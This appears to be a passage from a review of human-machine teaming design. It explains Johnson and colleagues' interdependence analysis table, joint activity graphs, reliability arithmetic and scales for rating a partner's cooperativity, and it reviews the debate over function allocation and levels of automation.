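Because the goal is sufficient support, the designer can test each display or control by checking whether it meets the requirement it was built for. One feature may meet several requirements, as when periodic progress reports show both how the work is going and when it is finished. A new feature can also change what the partners need elsewhere, so the method has the designer recheck the whole system after each change. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly address coordination overhead, though they expect the analysis to direct effort to where it helps most.

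The test depends on which situations the designer foresaw. A cockpit display may be sufficient in normal flight and still not show how much the automation is compensating for ice on a wing. Soft interdependence makes sufficiency harder to judge, because more help could nearly always improve something. Johnson and colleagues give no threshold, and it is hard to see what a general one would be.

### Measuring the three properties

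Researchers can test each property separately. In Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness, the researcher stops a simulation, hides the displays and asks the operator about the current state. The same method could measure how observable a machine is. To measure predictability, researchers could ask operators what the machine will do next and score their answers. To measure directability, they could time how long operators take to change the machine's course. Johnson and colleagues instead counted how often their operator used particular views and controls in the competition. Such counts show which features the operator relied on, but not whether the operator needed others that were missing.

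In MITRE's guide, McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, such as pilot or mission manager, for 90 minutes each. Questions about the big picture reveal needs for observability, those about past and future reveal needs for predictability, and those about improvising reveal needs for directability. Engineers then turn the answers into requirements for the particular system.

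Attig and colleagues, from the Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Lübeck, asked people to rate a partner after working with it. Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale turns Bradshaw's eight characteristics into everyday statements that begin "I had the feeling that". One statement is about whether the agent could communicate its status. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). A second questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, has nine statements about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's.

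Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. In one, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on limited hints from their partners. Each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program derived from human play, and two with a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. They expected the learned program to be the hardest to understand and predict. On the cooperativity scale, human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learned program 2.4. The gap between the two programs was large (1.22 standard deviations), and the gap between human partners and the rule-based program was small (0.23).

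In the other two studies, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. The drivers did not complete the teaming scale because Attig and colleagues judged that the planner had too little agency to seem like a teammate. The cooperativity scale was highly consistent throughout. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different statements agree and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

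In the Hanabi study, ratings for observability, reliability and directability largely rose and fell together, and one underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers (47 to 55%). But Attig and colleagues had written the statements to measure a single quality, and they dropped one of the original 15 partly because it fitted badly. Someone who likes a partner may also rate it well on everything. To test whether the properties are independent, an experiment would have to vary one while holding the others constant, which this study did not do.

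Attig and colleagues suggest that designers could use the scores on single statements to identify which abilities a machine seems to lack. The scores tend to rise and fall together, which limits their use for this purpose, but the human partner did score lowest, at 3.6 to 3.8, on the four statements closest to transparency and predictability. This is probably because the rules of Hanabi stop players from simply telling each other what they are doing.

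The ratings may also partly measure skill. They correlated more strongly with how competent the partner seemed (0.74 on average) than with how transparent, understandable and predictable it seemed (0.68). Programs that learn with only one partner tend to make more mistakes with others, so the students may have marked down the learned program for playing badly. The students also found out whether each partner was a person or a program before they filled in the questionnaire. Attig and colleagues recommend comparing the ratings with objective results such as errors, which they have not yet done.

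The cooperativity scale measures only how the partner appears to the person. On the teaming scale, people also rate their own contribution, but these ratings barely changed between the human partner (4.5), the rule-based program (4.7) and the learned program (4.6), and answers to the three statements about their contribution agreed poorly with each other. Neither scale can measure how well a machine observes or predicts the person. Engineers could test that directly, for example by counting how often the machine correctly predicts its operator's next action.

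## How an interdependence analysis table is made and read

A designer who wants a machine to be observable, predictable and directable still has to work out what it should show, to whom and when. Johnson and colleagues created the interdependence analysis table for this purpose. It begins as an ordinary task analysis and adds columns in which the designer uses colours to rate how well each partner could do a piece of the work and how well the others could help.

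Their 2014 article presents the method as a cycle. The designer uses the table to find ways the partners could rely on each other, builds displays, controls or behaviours to support some of them, and then checks how each addition has affected the rest of the system. After this check, the designer often returns to the table.

### Setting up the table

Before making the table, the designer needs to know the task, the partners' abilities and the situation they will probably face. For example, the partners might be an office worker and a robot that fetches things. The left-hand columns hold a hierarchical task analysis, which for a mug of coffee might list the steps "go to the kitchen", "open the door", "find the right mug" and "bring it back".

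The designer lists the required capacities beside each subtask. Cognitive and goal-directed task analysis have a similar column, but they concentrate on what a worker has to know. Johnson and colleagues include anything one partner might supply to another, such as the ability to sense, recognise, decide or act. Opening a door, for example, requires finding the handle and turning it. A robot with a camera but no hand cannot open the door, yet it could tell a blind colleague where the handle is. A designer who wrote down only "open the door" would probably miss this way for the robot to help.

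The remaining columns show who might do the work, grouped into role alternatives. Each alternative has a column for the performer, who mainly does the subtask, followed by one or more columns for supporting team members, who might help. The columns can stand for particular people, categories or roles. The designer then adds at least one more alternative with a different performer. If there are only two partners, they swap roles.

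Swapping the roles matters because the person and the robot can each help the other. If the robot is always the performer, the table covers only the ways a person could help the robot. With the person as performer, the designer must also consider how the robot could help, such as by quickly calculating the shortest route. Johnson and colleagues compare the alternatives to the settings that a system with adjustable autonomy switches between, but the table also covers the help available within each setting.

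With two partners, each capacity has a row of four cells to colour. If every member of a larger team takes a turn as performer, the number of cells per row is the square of the team's size, so three partners need nine cells and five need 25.

### The colours

The same four colours have different meanings for the performer and the supporting team member:

| Colour | Performer: can this partner do it? | Supporting team member: could this partner help? |
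|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Yes, but not with perfect reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Partly, but not well enough for the task | Help is required |
| Red | No | No |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the performer's colours with robots. A robot that can find its way around an office without help is green for navigation. One that usually recognises a coffee mug but sometimes fails is yellow for that task. One that can lift up to 50 pounds is orange for heavier loads, and one that cannot open doors is red for opening them.

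The supporter's column is orange for a person who can help lift a heavy load, because the robot cannot lift it alone. It is yellow for a person who can confirm which object is the mug, and green for a robot that can find the shortest route faster than a person.

The colours run from best to worst in the performer's column but not in the supporter's, which readers used to traffic lights can easily misread. A green supporter is no better a helper than an orange one. Green in the supporter's column means the work could go ahead without the help and would only lose some speed or ease. Orange marks hard interdependence, while yellow and green mark soft interdependence.

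Once the cells are coloured, the designer looks for useful pairs. Johnson and colleagues recommend three patterns:

- **A missing capacity that someone else can supply.** The performer is orange or red and a supporter is orange.
- **An unreliable capacity that someone else can back up.** The performer is yellow and so is a supporter.
- **An overlap.** The performer can manage alone, but a supporter could still improve the result.

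If the supporter is red, the performer must work alone, which is fine if the performer is green. If the performer is yellow, engineers can improve that step only by improving the performer. Balance was such a step in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, so Johnson and colleagues spent much of their effort making the robot's walking software reliable. If the performer is red or orange and every supporter is red, the team cannot do the step in that arrangement and needs another performer or a new ability.

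Designers don't have to support every pair. When both partners can do something, but imperfectly, Johnson and colleagues often recommend supporting both options so that one partner can try if the other fails. They advise against spending effort on the alternative when one partner is clearly better.

### A robot that cannot tell what it can drive over

Johnson and colleagues use Fong's collaborative control to show how a designer gets from the table to a working feature. His robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable. For instance, a range sensor can register tall grass as a solid object, like a rock.

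With the robot as performer and the remote operator as supporter, both are rated yellow for interpreting the obstacle, because the robot sometimes misinterprets it and the operator's opinion would make the interpretation more reliable. The table below adds illustrative ratings for two other capacities and for the alternative in which the operator drives. It assumes that the operator is out of sight of the robot and does not yet have a display.

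| Required capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green | Red | Red | Orange |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Steer past or around it | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |

The two right-hand columns describe remote control. The operator can choose a direction but relies on the robot for every view and every movement, so remote control contains two hard interdependences even though it seems to leave all the work to the person. The operator is rated only yellow for judgment because a picture can be misleading.

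Fong chose to keep the robot as performer and let the operator help with the judgment. From that choice, Johnson and colleagues derive a requirement of each kind:

- **Observability:** the operator must be able to see the obstacle, because nobody can interpret what they cannot sense.
- **Predictability:** the robot must reliably ask for help before it goes ahead.
- **Directability:** the operator's answer must change what the robot does.

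Each requirement names who has to observe, predict or direct what. An engineer can check whether the operator sees the obstacle, but "the robot should be transparent" is too vague to check. The observability requirement comes from reading two rows together. The operator is yellow for judging the obstacle but red for sensing it, so the robot has to supply the view. If Fong had chosen remote control, the list would have been different and probably longer, because the operator would have needed a continuous view and control over speed and direction.

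The designer then chooses a mechanism. Fong gave the operator a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was uncertain about an obstacle, the computer displayed a picture of it with a yes-or-no question, and the operator's answer determined what the robot did next. Together, the picture, question and answer meet all three requirements. Other mechanisms, such as a spoken question with a live video feed, could also meet them. Johnson and colleagues consider choosing a mechanism a creative task that no procedure will fully replace, and they judge a mechanism mainly by whether it is sufficient.

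A new mechanism changes the table. Once the operator has the picture, the red cell for sensing the obstacle is out of date. The operator also now has to notice the question, and people miss messages when they are busy. The designer could add a row for this, rate the operator yellow, and consider having the robot sound a tone. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues rated their robot's operator as able to see the hose only after they had built a video display, so their table described one moment in development.

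Fong's robot asks its question only when its software registers doubt, which is a further limit that the colours do not show. If the software confidently classifies a ditch as a shadow, the robot sends no picture, and the operator has no chance to correct it. A performer marked yellow may make errors that it can flag, errors that it cannot, or both, and the two kinds need different support. To catch errors that the robot does not flag, the operator would need to see its path even when it detects no problem.

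When the design passes this kind of check, Johnson and colleagues recommend the usual tests of performance and human factors, which the table does not replace.

### Joint activity graphs and workflows

The 2014 table arranges subtasks in a hierarchy, which doesn't show whether two subtasks must happen in order or can overlap, or whether both are necessary or either is enough. Researchers at IHMC revised the method in 2018 to include this information. They described the work with a joint activity graph, a tree of activities with rules for combining them. The graph doesn't specify who does each activity.

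Their example was aircraft collision avoidance. In a simplified version, an airliner meets other traffic, and a person or machine must detect the other aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and fly it. These activities are sequential, and an "and" connects them because all three must succeed.

Detection divides further into two activities that can happen in parallel. A pilot can look out of the window, and a collision avoidance system can pick up signals from the other aircraft's transponder, a radio device that reports its identity and altitude. An "or" connects the two because one successful detection is enough.

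*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), also from IHMC, turned the graph into a formal structure that software can run. It defines an activity by five components:

activity = (J, s, I, O, B)

J is the set of smaller activities inside the larger activity. I and O are the larger activity's inputs and outputs. B is the set of bindings, which specify which activity's output another activity uses as input. The synthesis function s computes the result of the whole from the results of the parts.

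The article illustrates the synthesis function with the example of going to lunch, which consists of eating and paying. If the function is "and", lunch succeeds only if the person does both. If it is "or", lunch also succeeds when the person eats and leaves without paying. The function can also be numerical, such as the minimum or the average of the parts' results.

Bindings can determine the order of work without a separate rule. For example, choosing a manoeuvre requires the other aircraft's position, which detection produces, so detection has to come first. Activities with no such constraint between them can run in parallel by default.

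Bindings also show who needs which information. If the other aircraft turns, its new position matters to whoever is choosing the manoeuvre but may not matter to anyone else on board. In behaviour trees, a similar structure that began in video games, designers cannot easily see which activity relies on which information, because the trees were originally built for a single agent and their parts usually exchange data through a shared store.

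*Interdependence design principles in practice* leaves the team and its strategy out of the graph because teams change and the best strategy often depends on circumstances, while the activity stays mostly the same. The graph can still restrict who takes part. In a version of capture the flag that the IHMC researchers built for drones and stationary robotic mines, one drone can carry the flag, but drones can disable an opponent only by outnumbering it. A team with one drone left cannot do an activity that needs several participants, and software that tracks the team can detect this and drop the activity.

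How finely a designer divides an activity depends partly on who might do it. People grasp objects so reliably that the designer can treat a person's grasp as one step. A robot may need help finding the object or planning its approach, so the designer divides its grasp into parts that a person can see and influence.

When the designer puts the team's columns back beside the graph, each route from start to finish is a workflow. Suppose both the pilot and an automatic system can detect traffic, choose a manoeuvre and fly it. Choosing one performer for each activity gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 workflows, not counting help from the other partner. In one, the system detects the traffic, the pilot chooses the manoeuvre and the system flies it. In another, the system detects the traffic and chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it.

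Each workflow has its own requirements. If the system detects traffic and the pilot chooses the response, the pilot must see where the traffic is. If the system chooses and the pilot flies, the pilot must receive a clear instruction in time to follow it. A display or control is usually needed where work passes from one partner to the other, to convey the result. If a performer is rated red for a step, every workflow that relies on that performer for the step is ruled out. If only one workflow remains, the team fails if any step in it fails.

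Several workflows can create a different problem when two partners do the same step at once. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, the collision avoidance system on a Russian airliner told its crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose own system had told its crew to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

A designer might reasonably have rated both the controller and the system green for choosing a manoeuvre. But for safety, pilots also needed a rule for when the two disagreed, and international guidance later made clear that they should follow the system. *Interdependence design principles in practice* uses the term "team synthesis" for combining several partners' results, and treats it separately from combining the results of subtasks. A team can accept either answer from two detectors joined by "or", but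 it needs a rule for choosing between opposite instructions.

### What the colours do not compute

Workflows show the designer which routes exist, but the colours do not show how well each one would work. Yellow can mean a machine that fails once a year or one that fails every few minutes, so the designer cannot multiply the ratings along a route to calculate its reliability.

Suppose that a collision avoidance system detects 80% of dangerous aircraft and chooses the right manoeuvre for 90% of those it detects. The table marks it yellow for both capacities, which doesn't show that it would handle 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of dangerous encounters if nothing else goes wrong.

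Now add a pilot who watches through the window and reports aircraft to the system. The pilot catches 70% of the aircraft that the system misses and introduces no new errors. The system misses 20%, so the pilot recovers 14 percentage points, and the pair detects 94%. The system still has to choose the manoeuvre, so the pair handles 0.94 × 0.90, or about 85%, of encounters. In general:

success = [s + (1 − s) × c] × d

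Here s is the chance that the system senses the danger, c is the chance that the partner catches a sensing error, and d is the chance of a right decision afterwards.

The catch rate c applies only to cases that the system misses, and these may be unusually difficult. A small glider with no transponder, for example, is invisible to the system and also hard to see by eye. If cases like this cut the catch rate from 70% to 35%, the pair detects 87% of the aircraft and handles about 78% of encounters. The pilot's cell is yellow at both catch rates, although the lower rate halves the pilot's contribution.

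The partner can also introduce errors. If the catch rate stays at 35% but the pilot persuades the system to ignore about 9% of the aircraft it had detected correctly, the pilot's help and harm cancel out, and the pair does no better than the system alone. The supporter's column has no colour for help that makes performance worse.

The benefit also depends on which step the pilot supports. If the pilot caught 70% of the system's wrong decisions but none of its detection errors, the pair would handle about 78% of encounters, compared with 85% if the pilot caught 70% of the detection errors instead. Supporting detection helps more because it is the weaker step and has more errors to catch. In the table, both steps would still have a yellow performer beside a yellow supporter.

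The table is still useful as a formative tool, meant to guide a design before it exists, when designers often have no such figures. Summative tests on the finished system can supply them. The arithmetic is a reason for designers to write down a rough failure rate wherever they have one, especially if they plan to compare workflows.

Tai (2021), in a thesis summary on human-machine teams, suggested that researchers look at adding the required specification for each capacity to the table. An orange cell could then show that the robot lifts 50 pounds and the load weighs 70. Tai also proposed looking for categories that do not rely on colour, which would help readers who cannot easily tell red from green.

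Even with figures, a designer would need to know what to aim for. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) tried out a variant of the table with small groups. Members of one group complained that it gave no criteria for choosing among the workable arrangements, and one of them wanted to know the consequences of giving a function to a person or to a machine.

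Centeio Jorge and colleagues had considered a second table for workload and time, but people in an earlier trial told them the figures, such as how much work it is to chop ten potatoes, would be very hard to get. They left the choice to the designer.

### Subjectivity, time and expertise

A fair objection is that the ratings depend on who makes them. Centeio Jorge and colleagues, including Jonker, who co-wrote the 2014 article, offer some evidence on this. Their variant uses ticks and crosses instead of colours, and it rates a partner's willingness and outside conditions as well as ability. They asked two firefighters and three researchers to fill it in together for a robot searching a burning building.

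During the exercise the group made 34 comments or questions about what the terms meant, mostly about roles. One participant thought a remotely controlled robot and its operator were doing the job jointly, while another thought the operator was only supporting the robot. The two would have filled in the table differently while agreeing on everything the robot and operator did.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues recommend dividing such a task further. Both the operator and the robot can decide where the robot goes next, but only the robot can move itself there. The table for Fong's robot separates judging from steering in the same way. Dividing the task resolves some disagreements about roles but makes the table longer, and analysts can still disagree about whether a partner should be rated yellow or green.

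Johnson and colleagues claim that their method is repeatable and provides reasonable criteria for evaluating a design, though they concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. The criteria do help, because testing whether a mechanism meets its requirement may reveal a bad rating. But different people can still get different results from a repeatable procedure, and the 2014 article does not test whether two teams would produce similar tables. The 2024 trial could not test this either, because its five participants filled in a single table together.

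Disagreement over a cell can also be useful. When two engineers colour a cell differently, they learn before building anything that they expect different things of the machine. One participant in the 2024 trial valued the table as a way to start a discussion, and the group agreed on the final result.

The second complaint, that the analysis takes too long, also has some support. An early version by Centeio Jorge and colleagues required 24 entries for every task, which the people who tried it found overwhelming. The later version cut this to nine by asking only whether the person alone, the machine alone or the two together were able, willing and free to do the task. Software then worked out the possible supporting roles, assuming that partners who can do a task together can also support each other.

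The shorter table loses information. A partner may be able to share a job equally but not be useful as an occasional helper, and the software's assumption hides this. Some participants wanted more choices than yes and no. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that a guided conversation could gather the answers with less effort than filling in cells.

Changed circumstances can also make a finished table wrong. A kitchen robot may be allowed to use a knife in an empty room but not when someone is standing next to it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest writing the circumstance into the task, as in "hold a knife when a person is nearby", so that the rating stays valid. One participant said the table would not suit rapidly changing situations, which is probably right if people fill it in by hand during the work. However, a designer who foresees the situations can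 do most of the analysis beforehand.

In reply to the complaint about time, Johnson and colleagues argue that the analysis can save more engineering work than it requires, because it shows which abilities a machine can do without. Their evidence comes from their own project, which had no comparison group. *Interdependence design principles in practice* adds that designers can reuse joint activity graphs. A graph for grasping an object keeps its rules and data links when a designer puts it into a larger task. The designer still has to recheck the ratings, because the new partners may have different abilities.

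Johnson and colleagues describe the method as simple to follow, but it depends on a good task analysis and sound knowledge of the partners and their surroundings. Few people know both firefighting and robotics, for example, which is a reason to fill in the table as a group. Johnson and colleagues call the method a starting point that does not cover every pitfall, and they promised design principles to help people use it. One principle IHMC later adopted is to design all work as joint work, even if one partner could do it alone.

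That principle guards against wrongly rating a supporter red, the mistake an inexperienced analyst is least likely to discover. Nobody builds the support, so nothing reveals the missed opportunity. If the analyst wrongly rates a supporter yellow, the engineers will probably notice when they build the feature and it does not help. Swapping the roles and rechecking the table after each change give the analyst more chances to spot a wrong red rating, but both depend on someone imagining help that the system does not yet provide.

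## The argument against function allocation, and the replies

The interdependence analysis table grew out of an argument that designers go wrong when they begin by dividing the work. Its authors spread the argument over several publications. The title of their 2010 paper gives the conclusion, that interdependence must shape autonomy, and in 2011 Johnson and colleagues published the longest part, a list of six numbered problems with levels of automation. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

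1. Function allocation treats the parts of a task as separable, so that a designer can give each part to a person or a machine.
2. In practice, automating one part changes the others.
3. A team's performance depends mainly on the relations between the parts, which an allocation leaves out.
4. Levels of automation are not a true order, and they apply only to a single decision.
5. Levels help to label and compare finished designs but do not help anyone make a new one.
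6. Designers should therefore work out the interdependence first and let it determine what they automate.

The two premises about levels apply only to the ten-level scale. A designer could drop the scale and still divide work between people and machines. Several people who replied to the argument gave up part of the scale but kept function allocation.

Many of the replies appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2017 and 2018. David Kaber, who had developed a well-known set of levels of automation with Mica Endsley, defended such levels in a position paper while admitting faults in the evidence for them. The journal published responses from other researchers, including *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* by Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich.

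### Separating the parts of a task

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon wrote that older management theory treated the division of work as an assignment problem, in which a manager groups a list of activities into jobs and departments at the lowest total cost. The problem is much easier if the cost of one activity does not depend on who does the others. They thought planners could fit interdependent activities together beforehand if the pattern was stable, and that trouble came when one activity depended on events that nobody could fully predict. By that standard, function allocation should work well on a bottling line but badly in a collapsed building.

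Johnson and colleagues distinguish task work from teamwork. In Sheridan and Verplank's scheme, getting the options, selecting an action and starting it are task work, because one party can do each of them alone. Requesting options, approving an action and reporting the result are teamwork, because each involves both parties. Johnson and colleagues accept that designers can reasonably break down task work by looking at individual abilities, but they deny that teamwork can be broken down the same way, because most of it happens during the task.

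Johnson and colleagues use the example of level 6, where the computer has to announce its choice early enough for the person to stop it. The person must be following the computer's work and have a way to stop it. Sheridan and Verplank's list of functions has no "stop". Johnson and colleagues suspect that the pair overlooked it because they were treating the activity as a sequence of steps.

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, defend allocation without assuming that the parts are separable. They set five requirements:

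1. Each agent can perform every function it receives.
2. Each agent can perform all of its functions together.
3. The team can carry out the allocation with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The allocation suits the way the work unfolds over time.
5. The allocation results from deliberate design decisions.

An airliner's descent shows why a designer cannot check functions one at a time. Suppose the pilot flies the descent by hand while an automatic throttle holds the speed. Each can do its own part, but when the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up, the throttle cuts engine power, and the aircraft sinks faster than the pilot intended. The pilot and the throttle have to keep adjusting to each other, and the original list of functions did not include this adjustment.

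Feigh and Pritchett call such work teamwork functions and expect every allocation to create some. The companion paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, adds that many important features of an allocation show up only in simulation or real operation, particularly when the partners' actions are tightly coupled. This concedes much of the premise that the parts are not separable. The same problem affects interdependence analysis, because a designer who colours cells is also judging tightly coupled work on paper.

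### The substitution myth

Christoffersen and Woods used the term "substitution myth" for the common belief that a machine can take over a human activity "without otherwise affecting the operation of the system".

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a small change to their level 6 system. At first the computer collects the options and waits for the person to request a selection. The designer then lets it select an action without waiting. This is a modest step up on a scale of levels, but the person can no longer decide when the selection starts, which makes the computer less directable, and no longer sees the options, which makes it less transparent. The person also loses the chance to notice a good option that the computer ranked low.

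Kaber (2019), a defender of levels of automation, gives one of the clearest examples in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. Cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping handle frequent, minor hazards, while the driver must be ready to take over immediately for the complicated ones. Drivers who rely on these systems get less practice, so they may become worse at handling the hazards left to them. Engineers are trying to automate the handling of some of those hazards, but Kaber worries that drivers will lose the skill faster than engineers can build the replacement. He notes that the same thing happened with airliners when computer screens replaced the older instruments.

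Endsley calls a similar pattern the automation conundrum. According to the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the more automation a system has and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

The reply to the charge is that leading allocation theorists never believed the myth. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Sheridan and Verplank predicted in 1978 that computers would replace some human functions and place greater demands on others, increasing the need for good interaction. The reply is accurate about the theorists, but it is less useful to an engineer who works from only the Fitts list or the condensed ten levels, since neither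 mentions side effects.

A disagreement remains about which changes matter. Allocation researchers mostly look at changes in the operator, such as workload, awareness and lost skill, while Johnson and colleagues look at changes in what the person and the machine need from each other. With the cars, an allocation researcher might give some of the steering back to the driver. A coactive designer might have the car show when it is losing track of the lane markings, so the driver can get ready. The two remedies are compatible, and Kaber himself recommends designing automation and its interface around how drivers behave on particular kinds of road.

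### The relations between the parts

Johnson and colleagues write that teamwork is largely about improving each member's performance, "not merely effective task distribution". They take this view partly from the "Un-Fitts list", which Hoffman, Woods and others proposed in 2002. It describes how people and machines can extend each other's competence and make up for each other's limits.

Planning the footsteps of a walking robot shows how much the relation between partners can matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot has to cross rubble in 20 steps. An operator needs 6 seconds to place each step by hand. A planning program places all 20 in 2 seconds, but each step has a 1 in 20 chance of landing on a loose block. The operator needs 20 seconds to check a planned path and always spots a bad step. The chance that a path has no bad steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

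| Arrangement | Average planning time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator places every step | 120 seconds | Safe path |
| Planner works alone | 2 seconds | 64% of paths contain a bad step |
| Planner proposes, operator accepts or rejects the whole path | About 61 seconds | Safe path |
| Planner proposes, operator moves the bad steps | 28 seconds | Safe path |

When the operator can only accept or reject a path, each attempt takes 22 seconds, and the pair needs about 2.8 attempts on average, assuming the planner proposes a fresh path each time. When the operator can move single steps, the pair needs only one attempt and, on average, one 6-second correction.

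In the last two arrangements the program plans and the person checks. Both would probably count as level 5, in which the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, yet one takes more than twice as long as the other. The difference comes from whether the program accepts a change to part of its plan.

An allocation researcher could answer that the designer left out a function. If the list had included "move a bad step" and assigned it to the operator, the allocation would have described the faster arrangement correctly. This is true, but a designer would add that line only after noticing that a person could help at that point. The supporting team member's column prompts designers to look for such help, while the Fitts list and the levels do not.

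The example also shows that the premise is overstated. If the planner misplaced only one step in 2,000, about 99% of its paths would have no bad step. Checking each path would take 20 seconds and rarely catch an error, so most teams would do better to improve the planner or let it work alone. The relation between the partners matters most when each is good but not good enough to work alone. Johnson and colleagues' Virtual Robotics Challenge was such a case, which may be why the premise seemed obvious to them.

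By 2019, allocation researchers had begun to include these relations in their own methods. Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed ways to allocate functions in teams of people and autonomous machines, and grouped them by the activity they support. The activities are analysing what the work demands, exploring ways to distribute it, examining the interdependence between people and machines in routine and unexpected conditions, and comparing the options. Roth and colleagues see allocation as a search through a "trade-space", a set of options that each give up something another provides. They want designers to look well beyond the Fitts list and the levels.

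*Function allocation in complex systems* proposes widening allocation in a different direction, to include the whole organisation around a task and involve the people who commission, sponsor, implement and use a system. Coactive design also leaves out this wider context. For example, a company that buys a robot in order to employ fewer operators has already settled much about how the work will be done before any engineer starts an interdependence analysis.

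### Whether levels form an order

Johnson and colleagues doubt that each step on a scale from 1 to 10 has more of something than the one below, as the numbering suggests. The party that gets the options may hold most of the power if it can filter them and the other party has no other way to find out what they are, even though getting options seems a lower function than selecting one. Johnson and colleagues also argue that whether starting an action ranks above reporting on it depends on how critical the action and the report are.

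A single number also doesn't distinguish the two senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Their level 6 system looks semiautonomous because 6 is near the middle of the scale, but it is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. They would replace the scale with several task-specific dimensions.

Airlines reached a similar view from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how crews use automated flight systems. Several airlines had begun with strict definitions of levels of automation in a simple hierarchy. After using them, some concluded that the definitions were based on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", because pilots can choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently and in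 many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

Oil drilling engineers had a similar experience. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger went through two published sets of levels of automation, one of them Sheridan and Verplank's, and asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. He told Jamieson, who was in the room, that drilling engineers considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose".

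Cars are the main example used to defend levels of automation. The engineering body SAE adopted levels of driving automation, and Kaber cited them as evidence that such levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the SAE scheme leaves out automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect speed and steering, which the scheme counts as part of driving.

Miller (2017) objects to any scheme of levels. The relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in several dimensions, but levels divide them into blocks that designers then treat as uniform. His counterexample is an ordinary automated e-mail filter, which might delete obvious junk without asking, move doubtful messages to a folder, and merely highlight those it classifies as important. A single level for the whole filter, or even one for each stage of its information processing, misrepresents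 what it does and how it interacts with its user. According to Kaber's summary, Miller still thinks that levels can reveal some causal links between automation and human performance. He thinks they lack an account of how the partners share an understanding of the task and negotiate over who does what.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a looser ordering, the degree of automation. The degree rises as automation takes more responsibility and does so at later stages, such as deciding rather than gathering information. Wickens argues that as the degree rises, routine work tends to go better and take less effort, but people notice less of what is happening and cope worse when the automation fails. He also argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of this model can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

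A trade-off of this kind has the merit of being testable. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the 18 studies in a 2014 review by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and others, and found only four with participants who were not students. They added their own experiment, unpublished at the time, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. Across these five studies, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance in one, worse performance in another, and no clear difference in the other three. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation improved as more of their procedures were automated, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Five studies are too few to refute the model, but they make it risky to rely on in a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that it may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

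In Endsley's model of how people oversee autonomous systems, the level of automation is only one of several design choices, along with the interface and the way the person and the system interact. The level can differ between functions and change over time. This answers the objection that Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale only for a single decision, because a designer can rate each function separately at each moment. For one function, parts of the scale's order are fairly secure, such as the step from approval at level 5 to a veto at level 6. The order is weakest at levels 7 to 9, which differ only in whether the computer reports what it has done.

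### Whether levels guide design

Johnson and colleagues say that levels of automation leave a designer with only one option, which is to "build it and try it", then build something else and compare the results. An engineer who knows that a system is at level 6 still does not know what to put on the screen.

Sheridan replies that he never meant the levels of automation to guide design. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Communications of the ACM*, quote him as saying in 2018 that they were not "a prescription for designing automation". His book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* mentions that the levels have been criticized for lacking design guidance, which the 1978 report did not attempt to provide. He wanted to counter the notion that a system is either automated or not. But the 2000 paper he wrote with Parasuraman and Wickens offered its types and levels as "an objective basis" for choosing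 which functions to automate and how far, so designers had some reason to treat levels as guidance.

Kaber defends levels of automation on practical grounds. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he finds them handy and is reluctant to give them up before something better exists. He admits that the experimental results conflict, and wants researchers to describe in more detail how people respond at each level, so that designers can look up the probable effects.

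Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such a research programme is feasible. They cite a 1985 article in which Harold Price concluded that allocation methods need large amounts of performance data, calibrated to each new design, and that such data "probably never will" exist. More than 30 years later, they saw no sign that he was wrong. They also quote Nehemiah Jordan, who in 1963 blamed the lack of progress in allocation on faulty concepts, while others blamed a shortage of facts. They argue that after 65 years, researchers should be willing to drop a theory that predicts poorly, even without a replacement.

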